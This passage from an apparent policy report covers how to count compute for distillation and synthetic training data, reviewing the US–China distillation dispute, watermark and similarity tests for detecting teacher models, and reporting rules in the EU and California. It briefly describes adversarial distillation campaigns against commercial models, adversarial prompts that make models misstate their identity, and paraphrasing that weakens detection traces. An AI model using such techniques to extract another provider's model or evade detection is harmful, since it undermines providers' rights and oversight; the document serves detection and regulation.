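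None of the three developers that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about the June letter. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder".

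Chinese officials were milder in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official whom Reuters interviewed.

### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The same official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" Chinese developers' progress.

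The dispute affects how analysts read compute figures. Anthropic argues that people who don't know about the distillation wrongly take Chinese developers' fast progress as evidence that they can innovate around American limits on chip exports. On this view, counting only the student's own compute makes its developer look more efficient than it is. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument holds if the teacher did contribute much of the student's capability.

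Lambert doubts that the contribution was crucial. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but he estimates hundreds of billions of tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, which he thinks could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. He also argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because a student has to generate its own attempts. He adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one.

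DeepSeek's own student models gained a great deal from data that took at most about 0.1% of their training compute, so small amounts of compute don't settle the question in his favour. Large exchange counts don't settle it in Washington's favour either, because they measure what a developer collected, not what its model learned. The best evidence would be a copy of Kimi or Qwen trained without the American data, but nobody has published one. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving in compute, which would account for part of the roughly tenfold gap it sees between the leading developers and poorer rivals. That makes distillation an important factor, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main one.

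### Who should answer for the compute

It is reasonable to count bought generation toward the student's compute. The buyer chose how many tokens to order and paid for the computation, even though it ran on someone else's chips. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" because a developer that can't get enough chips can buy a model's answers instead. A developer already has to count training on chips it rents from a cloud company, and buying a teacher's output is much the same.

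The teacher's training happened before the purchase and would have happened without it, and the buyer usually can't find out how much compute it took. If all of that compute counted toward the student, a small company could come under a law without knowing it by buying a few thousand answers from a model of unknown size. One objection is that it shouldn't matter who used the compute, because a threshold exists to identify capable models, not to assign blame. But a developer needs to know before it starts whether a law will apply.

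Separate reports from the buyer and the seller would help. The buyer could tell the regulator which version of the teacher it used and how many tokens it bought, and the seller could supply the teacher's size and training compute in confidence. The regulator would calculate the compute from both reports, and neither company would see the other's figures. In the EU, the seller must already notify the Commission if its own model passes 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission should have the training total for many large teachers.

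This arrangement works only if the regulator has jurisdiction over both companies. It also fails when the student's developer has used the teacher in breach of the owner's terms, because the developer then has a strong reason not to report it. A regulator could accept a compute total that includes generation but doesn't name the teacher. This would make honest reporting less risky for the developer, but the total would be much harder to check.

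### What sellers could disclose

Sellers could make buyers' estimates much more accurate by publishing compute per token, but this would reveal the size of their models, because the number of active parameters is roughly half the FLOP per token. Giving each customer the total compute for its own account would reveal the same thing, because the customer could divide that total by the number of tokens it bought.

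A ceiling would reveal less and would be enough for most buyers. If a seller certified that its service never uses more than 10^12 FLOP per token, someone who bought 100 billion tokens would know that generation added at most 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the EU threshold. The ceiling could allow for long contexts and for services that pass requests between several models. To protect themselves, sellers might set it too high, but that would matter only to very large buyers. A developer that buys trillions of tokens would need a more precise figure, which the seller could give to the regulator instead of to the developer.

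The agencies advise sellers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The teacher would still use the compute, but the student would learn less from it, so generation compute would be an even poorer guide to what the student can do.

### The same compute in two reports

Suppose one company trains the example teacher and sells the teacher's text to another company, which trains the student. Under a full charge, the first reports 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the teacher and the second reports 4.9 × 10^25 for the student. The reports add up to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the two companies used only 4.9 × 10^25 between them.

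This is not a problem for a threshold, which applies to one model at a time, but it would mislead a statistician who added up the reports to estimate the industry's compute use. The solution is to list the teacher's training on a separate line in the student's report and leave that line out of the total.

Generation compute raises the same difficulty when several students share the data. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can keep the useful answers from one expensive query to an American model and reuse them. If the example developer's text trained three students, each student's total would include all 8 × 10^24 FLOP of generation, so adding the totals would count 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of generation. An identifier for each dataset would let a statistician count its generation compute only once.

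It is also possible that neither company reports the generation. The seller may treat the work as serving a customer, which adds nothing to its own model's training total. The buyer may say it bought data and ran no teacher. If the law covers only compute the developer uses itself, both could be right, and the example student's 8 × 10^24 FLOP of generation would appear in neither total. A regulator can prevent this by assigning the generation compute to whoever trains on the output, regardless of whose chips produced it.

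## Detecting that a model was trained on another model's outputs

A developer may leave a teacher out of its compute report, deliberately or because it doesn't know that a model wrote some of its training text. An outsider can then look for traces of the teacher in the student. The methods for doing this differ in what they require from the teacher's owner and from the student.

| Method | Needs from the teacher's owner | Needs from the student |
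|---|---|---|
| Watermark test on weights | The secret key | Weights, or probabilities for each next token |
| Watermark test on answers | The secret key and new text from the teacher | Answers only |
| Recognising the teacher's wording | Nothing beyond ordinary answers | Answers only |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Nothing, if the teacher's reasoning is visible | Token probabilities from the student and the earlier version |
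| Usage monitoring | Its logs | Nothing |
| Performance for reported compute | Nothing | Benchmark scores and the reported figure |

### Watermarks that pass into the student

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, before each new token, software uses a secret key and the previous few tokens to pick a new "green list" from the vocabulary, then makes the tokens on that list slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count how many green tokens a text contains.

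*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) showed that a student picks up a faint version of this pattern. When a short sequence of tokens from its training text recurs, the student tends to choose the green token that followed it in training. The effect is too weak to see in a single answer, so the test scores hundreds of thousands of tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a student not trained on watermarked text should choose about 56,250 green tokens out of 225,000. A student that chooses 57,250 is 0.4 percentage points above that, and chance alone would produce an excess at least this large less than once in a million tests. This probability is the p-value, and a lower p-value is stronger evidence that the student was trained on watermarked text.

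In the main experiment, a Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, and the researchers fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked examples. The results depended on whether the teacher's owner had the student's weights and whether it knew which texts the student had trained on.

| | Owner knows the training texts | Owner has only similar texts |
|---|---|---|
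| Student's weights | p below 10^-30 with 1% of the data watermarked | p below 10^-5 with 5% |
| Student's answers only | p below 10^-10 with 1% | p below 10^-5 with at least 10% |

The test must ignore phrases that already appear in the prompt, because a model may copy them. When the answers-only test counted those phrases, it gave an average p-value below 10^-30 for models that had not been trained on watermarked text.

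In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) later tried this on reasoning models, training a 3-billion-parameter student on about 2,000 to 2,400 mathematics solutions from a watermarked teacher. They tested three watermarks, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini, and clearly detected all three in the student. The student's score on school-level problems rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, about as much as with unmarked solutions, so the watermarks didn't make the data noticeably less useful. The teacher's owner can run this test only with the watermark key, the student's weights and the solutions the student trained on.

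An owner can also design a watermark for students to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student while the teacher writes. If q(v) is the stand-in's probability for token v, they raise or lower the teacher's score for v in proportion to

q(v) × (g(v) − total probability of all green tokens)

where g(v) is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. This favours green tokens that a student would already find plausible and so would learn easily. With the teacher's accuracy on school-level mathematics held equal, the p-value fell from 0.09 with an ordinary green-list watermark to 0.01. That is an improvement, but a test at that level would still flag one innocent model in a hundred.

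### Watermark tests that need only answers

Many students are available only through a chat service, which hides their weights and probabilities. The strongest published test for this situation is from Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*. It looks for the direction in which watermarked text pushes a model's parameters:

1. The teacher answers a set of questions many times, once with its real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that its owner never used.
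2. For each set of answers, the tester calculates how the parameters of a small, unrelated model would have to change to make those answers more likely. The tester does the same for the student's answers to other questions.
3. The tester removes the changes that ordinary models' answers also produce, which mostly reflect the subject and format.
4. The tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining changes match the student's.

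The p-value is the real key's position in the ranking divided by 1,000:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) ÷ 1,000

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models, built on 24 different base models, for each version of the watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one previous token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the teacher's task.

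The tester also has to guess what the student learned from the teacher. All the students had trained on mathematics problems from one collection. With the three-token watermark and a false positive rate of 1%, a variant of the test detected 83% of students when it used other problems from that collection. It detected 10% with school-level word problems and 4% with programming questions. A negative result is therefore weak evidence about subjects the tester didn't try.

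The share of watermarked text matters even more. The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training solutions carried the three-token watermark, and detected over 90% of students once three-quarters did. In the example model, teacher-written text is an eighth of the training data, close to the level where the test failed. But these students trained on 1,900 solutions, while that eighth is 2.5 trillion tokens, and none of the experiments described here covers pre-training on that scale.

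None of these tests works on text a teacher model generated before its owner began watermarking. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID to comply with the EU AI Act, and that it would add watermarks to older models over the following months. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's watermarking has so far focused on images and audio.

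Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark is sparse in factual text and code, where often only one word is correct. This seriously limits its use for detecting distillation, since coding is one of the skills that Anthropic says Chinese developers wanted from Claude. Anthropic plans to offer a service that checks texts for the watermark, but it probably won't identify student models on its own, because Sander and colleagues found that ordinary watermark detection doesn't work on a student's answers.

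### Wording, similarity and mistaken identity

A student may also copy its teacher's writing habits, which an outsider can look for without a key. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained small GPT-2 students on text from five possible teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing words and phrases directly was almost useless. Grammatical patterns, such as an article followed by an adjective, a noun and a preposition ("a detailed study of"), worked better. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by the 50 most common four-word patterns.

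The classifier identified the correct teacher from five candidates 51 to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for random guessing. It always chose one of the five, so it would have named a teacher even for a model that had none.

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much models had been distilled. They had a model rate how similar other models' answers were to GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. High similarity is consistent with distillation, but models trained on similar web pages and for the same helpful style would also give similar answers.

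Lee and colleagues also used adversarial prompts to make models contradict their stated identity, and Qwen-Max often referred to Claude. Such answers are poor evidence of deliberate distillation, because a model can also learn them from the many web pages on which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude. Human reviewers rejected 10 to 22% of a sample of the contradictions found under the looser of two standards.

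Further training can also remove the slips without removing what the student learned. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B falsely identified itself as another known model in 21% of attempts before instruction training and 0.1% afterwards. The lower figure shows that Alibaba taught the model its name, but it doesn't measure how much teacher-written text the model had seen.

### Comparing a student with its earlier version

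Every competent language model finds some texts easy to predict, whoever wrote them. A tester who asks only how well a student predicts a teacher's text will therefore pick out teachers whose text is easy. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, avoid this by measuring how much the student has improved on an earlier version of itself:

Score = earlier version's loss on the teacher's text − student's loss on the same text

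The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. The earlier version can be the base model or the previous release in the same family. Subtracting its loss also removes what the student inherited from a base model it shares with many other students.

This method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven public models known to have learned from it. But the method needs the teacher's written reasoning. With only R1's final answers, it didn't identify the right teacher for any of the seven. Many companies hide their models' full reasoning, so the method can't be used to detect some of the most important teachers.

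Deciding whether a student was trained on any of the candidate teachers' outputs is harder. It requires a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the second, and the right threshold depends on the teacher.

| Test | Students detected | False alarms with the true teacher removed |
|---|---|---|
| Own students, threshold set using the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Own students, threshold set using other teachers | not reported as a total | 5 of 19 |
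| Public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

All six misses in the first row were students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write long reasoning. The second row applies to an investigator who suspects a teacher that nobody has tested before. About a quarter of the tests in that row gave a false alarm.

Rawat and colleagues found R1 to be the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B by a wide margin, using a November 2024 preview of QwQ-32B as the earlier model. The dates fit, since R1 came out in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March. The researchers call the finding preliminary, but it makes QwQ-32B weaker evidence that a developer could do without a teacher, which it seemed to show in the earlier comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning.

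Another approach is to train comparison models. Chen and Du (*Poster*, 2026) trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%, but they tried it on only one pair of small models.

Comparing two models' weights directly can show whether one started from the other's parameters. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, test for this by looking for structure that the models share. In experiments on small models, their score perfectly separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from both independent and distilled models, so it can't detect ordinary distillation. It could still help enforce the EU's rule that a developer who starts from existing parameters must count the compute used to train them.

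### What the teacher's owner can see

The owner of a teacher model can look for distillation in its own logs, without access to the student model. According to Rawat and colleagues, companies use request metadata, links between IP addresses, and signs that accounts share infrastructure. Anthropic's 2026 accusations rest largely on this kind of evidence.

The content of the requests is a weaker sign. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on adversarial distillation lists typical requests, such as asking a model to show its reasoning step by step, criticise a chain of reasoning, or explain how it grades answers. The brief adds that people also make all of these requests for harmless reasons. A company testing its own chatbot, for instance, may send thousands of answers to be graded. The error rates of this kind of monitoring don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't judge how many flagged accounts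 belonged to ordinary customers.

### False alarms and misleading positives

A false positive rate that sounds low can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 100 learned from a particular watermarked teacher. At a false positive rate of 5%, Chang and colleagues' test for the three-token watermark would correctly flag about 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag 45 others. At 0.1%, it would correctly flag about 45 and wrongly flag one. Testing the same models against twenty teachers would multiply the false alarms by about twenty, unless the regulator made the test stricter.

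Even a correct positive result does not show how the teacher's outputs got into the training data. A student whose developer never used the teacher can still pick up the teacher's trace from chatbot answers on ordinary web pages, like those in the training data of DeepSeek's V3-Base. Sander and colleagues note that people paid to write training data sometimes use a chatbot. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the data is private, and a watermark looks the same in the student whether the data was private or public.

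The trace may also have come through another model. If one student was trained on Claude's outputs and a second was trained on the first student's outputs, the second may resemble Claude without having been trained on any of Claude's text. Rawat and colleagues warn that their candidate teachers were probably trained on each other's outputs. An investigator who names the wrong teacher will also use the wrong model size when estimating generation compute.

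Models can resemble each other without distillation. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the outputs of 32 models, some of which share a base model or the same training data. It finds the similarities useful for tracing families of models but concludes that outputs can't reliably establish a model's exact origin.

These tests can also miss distillation, so a negative result does not rule it out. Paraphrasing the teacher's text weakens most of the traces these tests rely on, and later training on other material can weaken them too. A developer may do either for ordinary reasons, such as improving its data.

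### Models that do unusually well for their reported compute

Erben and colleagues suggest a check that needs no information about teacher models. A regulator could take a model's benchmark scores, use scaling laws to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach them, and compare that estimate with the compute the developer reported. They propose it for spot checks on models whose reported compute is well below the threshold.

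If distillation made the example student as capable as an ordinary model trained with three times as much compute, the check would give an estimate of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This would be noticeably higher than the developer's figure of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the student's own training.

Better algorithms would make a model stand out in the same way as distillation does. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, so a threefold reduction in compute takes about seven months. A distilled student with that reduction would therefore look just like an ordinary model whose algorithms were seven months ahead of those behind the comparison models. Reinforcement learning and training on the benchmark's own questions can also produce the same signal.

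Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference between two estimates of a developer's compute, one from chips and one from parameters, as evidence of a breach. A margin that wide would make sense here too, because the relationship between compute and scores is so uncertain. But it would miss most distilled students if distillation usually reduces compute by less than a factor of ten, as Epoch AI thinks.

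An unusually good score also doesn't show that a report is false. The example student's own training took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer has reported correctly if the rule counts only that training.

### From detection to a count

None of the tests on students estimates how many tokens the teacher processed, which a regulator needs to know to calculate generation compute.

The strength of a trace depends on training choices as much as on the amount of teacher text used, so strength alone can't be used to infer how much text the teacher generated. Sander and colleagues' p-values fell as the share of watermarked text rose, but they also fell when the text stayed the same and only the training changed. The p-value was about 10^-21 after one pass over the data and 10^-35 after four. Making each parameter update ten times larger lowered it from 10^-32 to 10^-58. Lee and colleagues' similarity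 score also rose, from 3.55 to 4.22 on one set of prompts, when they trained a model on the same answers three times instead of once.

Traces also appear after very little training. Rawat and colleagues could identify a student's teacher after the student had trained on 32 examples. If each example had 1,000 tokens, the example teacher would use about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP to write them, roughly three billionths of the EU threshold. A positive result is therefore compatible with generation compute anywhere from that figure up to the 8 × 10^24 FLOP that the teacher used.

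Some of the computation leaves no trace in the student. In the example, the developer threw away three-quarters of the teacher's text before training the student, so even a perfect measurement of the rest would give only a quarter of the true figure. Soft labels leave a larger gap. Producing them takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the example, but a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text should carry no watermark, because watermarks like SynthID change which token the teacher picks and not the underlying probabilities. Grading is equally hard to detect, because the student trains on the answers a grader selected and not on anything the grader wrote.

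Usage logs are the exception, because the teacher's owner knows the teacher's size and can count every token its service processed for a suspicious account, including answers that the student's developer later discarded. This is the information the EU's rule requires, but the logs don't show which student trained on the answers. The owner also has no logs of a developer running an open-weight teacher on its own chips.

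How much the missing quantity matters depends on the attribution rule. If a rule adds all of a teacher's training compute to the student's total, the regulator only has to identify the teacher and find out its training compute. New York's repealed clause also depended mainly on whether distillation had taken place. Current tests suit such rules better than they suit the EU's, but they are so sensitive that training on 32 examples could be enough to add a teacher's entire training compute to a student's total.

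Under the EU's rule, a positive test is more useful as a reason to investigate. Erben and colleagues point out that Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from a developer. If a developer reported no synthetic data and its model's answers carried a clear watermark, the Commission would have good grounds to ask where the training text came from and how many tokens the teacher had processed.

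## Records needed to report synthetic-data compute

Tests on a finished student can't show how many tokens its teacher processed, so the developer has to record that number while the teacher is running. The formulas for generation and grading determine what the records must contain.

### The minimum record

Generation and grading compute both depend on a model's active parameters and the number of tokens it processes, so a developer has to record both for each batch of data. The developer also has to record facts that attribution rules depend on, such as whether the data is public. The table shows one completed record for the example model.

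| Item | Why the count needs it | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Batch identifier | Prevents double counting | Batch 1 |
| Generating model and version | Identifies the teacher | The teacher's final version |
| Its active parameters | Set the compute per token | 400 billion |
| Tokens read | Take as much compute as tokens written | Short prompts, treated as zero |
| Tokens written, including hidden reasoning | Usually the largest quantity | 10 trillion |
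| Tokens discarded, out of those written | Some rules may leave them out | 7.5 trillion |
| Grader's active parameters, and tokens processed in all passes | Give the grading compute | 70 billion; 10 trillion |
| Whether the data is public | The EU exempts public data | No |
| Students trained on it | Links the batch to each student's total | The example student |
| How the developer got each figure | Lets others check it | Token counts from server logs; model sizes from design documents |

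Anyone with this record and the student's own size and token count can recompute the total:

Generation: 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Grading: 2 × 70 billion × 10 trillion = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Own training: 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer can use the same record under other rules. It shows how many tokens to leave out if a rule counts only the kept ones, and whether the EU's exemption for public data applies. If a rule includes the teacher's training, the developer needs one more entry, which it can keep once for each version of the teacher. For soft labels, the record would show 20 trillion tokens read and none written. A developer that recorded only a FLOP total couldn't make any of these adjustments.

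A batch should cover everything that one version of one model generated for one purpose. If two models of different sizes share a batch, nobody can recompute its total compute without knowing how many tokens each one processed. Failed attempts at hard problems should stay in the same batch as the successes, so that a developer can't leave them out of the total by calling them separate projects.

### What the EU and California require

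Three existing documents cover synthetic data, and none collects enough information to calculate its compute.

Every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In the section on synthetic data, developers report whether they generated any, in what medium, and with which models. They name models that are on the market and describe any others.

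The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a *Model Documentation Form*. Regulators see the completed form only on request and in confidence. California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to post documentation about their training data online.

| Item | EU public summary | EU documentation form | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
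| Generating model | Name or description | Within a written description | No |
| Its active parameters | No | No | No |
| Tokens read | No | No | No |
| Tokens written | No | No | Dataset sizes, in general ranges |
| Tokens discarded | No | No | No |
| Grading | AI feedback in reinforcement learning, but not data cleaning | General description of annotation and filtering | Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data |
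| Whether the data is public | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| Students trained on it | Only the models the summary covers | Only the model documented | Only the system documented |
| How the developer made estimates | No | For total training compute | No |

The example developer's public summary would give the teacher's name and a tick beside "more than 10 trillion tokens" for all the student's training text. The entry would look the same if the teacher had generated ten million tokens instead of ten trillion, which would have taken a millionth of the compute. The Commission wrote the template mainly for copyright holders and others who want to enforce their rights, and it deliberately limited the synthetic-data section to information about the models used, to protect trade secrets.

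California's law requires even less. Developers must state whether they used synthetic data generation but need not explain why. The law as enacted defines this as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition may not cover soft labels or text that a teacher model generates from an instruction alone.

The documentation form comes closest to providing these records. It includes the student's total training compute to two significant figures, the method used to estimate it, and the measured compute for running the model on a set task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. For the example teacher, that measurement would be about 8 × 10^16 FLOP, or 8 × 10^11 per token. If the teacher's developer has also completed the form, the EU's AI Office could calculate generation compute once it knew how many tokens the teacher had processed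 for the student. Adding that count to the student's form would fill the most important gap.

### What developers published in 2026

The model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (NVIDIA, 2026) discloses more than the EU template requires. NVIDIA trained the model, which has 3 billion active parameters, on more than 20 trillion tokens, using about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The card lists about 70 synthetic pre-training datasets and the models that generated each one, usually with the source material used.

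Thirty of these datasets have a stated size, and together they contain about 1.6 trillion tokens. Based on the published sizes of the models that generated them, producing these tokens took roughly 3 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the student's training compute. Much of the data was rewritten or translated from web pages, so the models probably processed about as many input tokens as they generated, which would double the estimate.

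The calculation can't go much further, because the card doesn't give the sizes of the other datasets or the number of discarded tokens, although NVIDIA filtered its post-training data "aggressively". Some entries also combine several generators. One dataset of 415.8 billion tokens came from two models, one with 3 billion active parameters and the other with 12 billion. The card doesn't give each model's share, so the compute used to generate the dataset could be anywhere between 2.5 × 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Another entry lists 14 models, one of which has 340 billion active parameters.

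The public summary that NVIDIA filed for the EU covers the whole Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family. It names dozens of outside models and eleven internal teachers, each with a speciality such as office work or competitive coding. It gives no token counts and doesn't match teachers to students, even though the largest model in the family has about 18 times as many active parameters as the smallest. The model card names GPT-5 as a source of some third-party data for reinforcement learning, but the summary's list of generators omits it, possibly because third-party data usually belongs in another section of the template, where developers don't have to name the generator.

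OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators and adds that OpenAI also used unnamed specialised internal and third-party models. It gives no amounts, so an outsider can't put even a rough upper limit on the generation compute.

Others are much worse than these two. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, who run the tracker *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries by early December 2026 and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. That is still progress since the spring, when Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) reported that no major provider had published one. According to the lab's notes on *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic doesn't list the models it used to generate synthetic data.

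The lab's grades are a poor guide to whether a summary helps with counting compute. The lab gives Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, an A+ for usefulness and the Nemotron family a C+. But the synthetic-data section of the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) contains only a tick for "yes". The lab grades how well summaries serve people such as copyright holders, who care more about which websites and datasets a developer used.

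Disclosures under California's law seem equally thin. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), early filings by OpenAI and Anthropic contained broad descriptions but no details of individual datasets.

### Itemised reports that an auditor can check

Casper and colleagues propose that developers report each activity separately, much as companies file financial accounts. Each entry would have six parts. The table shows what the example developer might write for generation, assuming H100 chips at 10% utilisation and $2 an hour.

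| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Activity and purpose | The teacher writes training text for the student |
| Reliance on open resources | None; the developer trained the teacher itself |
| Whether it only reduces risk | No |
| Estimates and reasons for them | Prompts treated as zero because they are short |
| Calculation | 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion |
| Final cost and compute | $45 million; 8 × 10^24 FLOP |

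Unlike the minimum record, this format includes the cost and a justification for each exemption the developer claims. It lacks a batch identifier and a list of the other student models that used the data, so a statistician couldn't tell whether two reports included the same generation. The token counts appear only if the developer shows its full calculation. The best report would use Casper and colleagues' entries as the summary and the batch records as the supporting evidence.

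To check the example entry, an auditor could count the 2.5 trillion kept tokens, which should still be in the developer's files. The other 7.5 trillion may be gone, so the auditor would compare the server logs with the chip records. Generating 10 trillion tokens should take 11 to 45 million H100-hours at 5 to 20% utilisation. If the records showed only 3 million hours, the chips would have needed to run at about 75% of their peak speed, which is implausible for text generation. The auditor would then know that either the token count was too high or some of the work had run elsewhere.

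### Datasets that outlast their teachers

A dataset can remain in use long after its creators have retired the model that generated it. Developers also build on each other's data. The Swiss team trained Apertus 1.5 partly on Nemotron-CC-v2.1, a web dataset that NVIDIA published. NVIDIA generated one mathematics dataset with three models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

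The compute record has to accompany the data. Each record should cover only the new computation and list the identifiers of the earlier batches used. If developers copied earlier totals into their own records, the same computation would be recorded again at every step.

Generation compute could be recorded in a label attached to each dataset. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, recommends documenting training datasets in a machine-readable format such as Croissant, which it helps to maintain, because such documentation is standardised and easy to search. The same format could also carry fields for generation compute.

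A label could give compute per kept token. The example data took 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP per kept token to generate and 5.6 × 10^11 to grade, so a developer that trained on 500 billion of the tokens could estimate its share as 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That estimate would be too low if the developer took only the answers to the hardest problems, which needed far more attempts than the rest. The label should also include the token counts and model sizes, because a developer can't use a single total to comply with a rule that leaves out grading or discarded text.

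### Mixed and rewritten text

The line between cleaning text and generating it is unclear. NVIDIA's model card lists 427.9 billion tokens of code in one table as text extracted from web pages, and the same number of tokens in another as synthetic data from Microsoft's phi-4. These are almost certainly the same data, which phi-4 generated as clean versions of messy pages. Generating them took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, more than any other dataset with a stated size. The EU template excludes the use of models to "clean or enrich" data, so a developer could reasonably leave such work out of its summary. A compute record should still include it, because the label doesn't change how much compute the work takes.

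Other collections mix human-written and model-written text. The Nemotron web collections contain 9.1 trillion tokens, of which at least 2.5 trillion are a mixture of new ordinary, translated and rephrased text. The card doesn't give the proportions, but an upper limit on compute may be enough. If a model with 12 billion active parameters had written all 2.5 trillion tokens and read the same number, it would have used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.2% of the EU threshold.

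When developers don't know the true figure, they should enter a limit like this and explain how they got it. They should also distinguish what they don't know from what they won't publish. NVIDIA does this to some extent, marking the generators of some datasets as "Unknown" and others as "Undisclosed". A regulator can ask the company for undisclosed information but can only estimate what is unknown.

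### Secrecy and the cost of record-keeping

A full record would reveal a teacher's size and a lot about how a company makes its training data, so most of it should go to the regulator in confidence, as the EU's documentation form already does. The public version could name the generating models and give one FLOP total for all synthetic data. If the developer used several teachers, that total would reveal little about any one of them. If it used only one, it would also have to keep the token count private to hide the teacher's size.

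Despite Microsoft's objection to tracking synthetic data, keeping the records should take little effort if the developer starts when it generates the data, because the software that runs a model can count tokens as it processes them. NVIDIA already keeps much of the other information for dozens of datasets. Reconstructing old records is much harder, especially if the developer has deleted the discarded text. Reporting rules could copy the EU template, which lets developers leave gaps for models released before August 2025 if the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they explain why.

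Developers far from a threshold don't need this much detail. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's own training and the generation estimated above come to less than 5% of the EU threshold. Even if the datasets without a stated size took ten times as much compute as the others, the total would be about 12%.

When a total is close to a threshold, the largest entries need the most care. If the example developer overestimated the grader's size by 30%, its total would be about 3% too high, whereas the same error in the teacher's size would make the total 18% too high.
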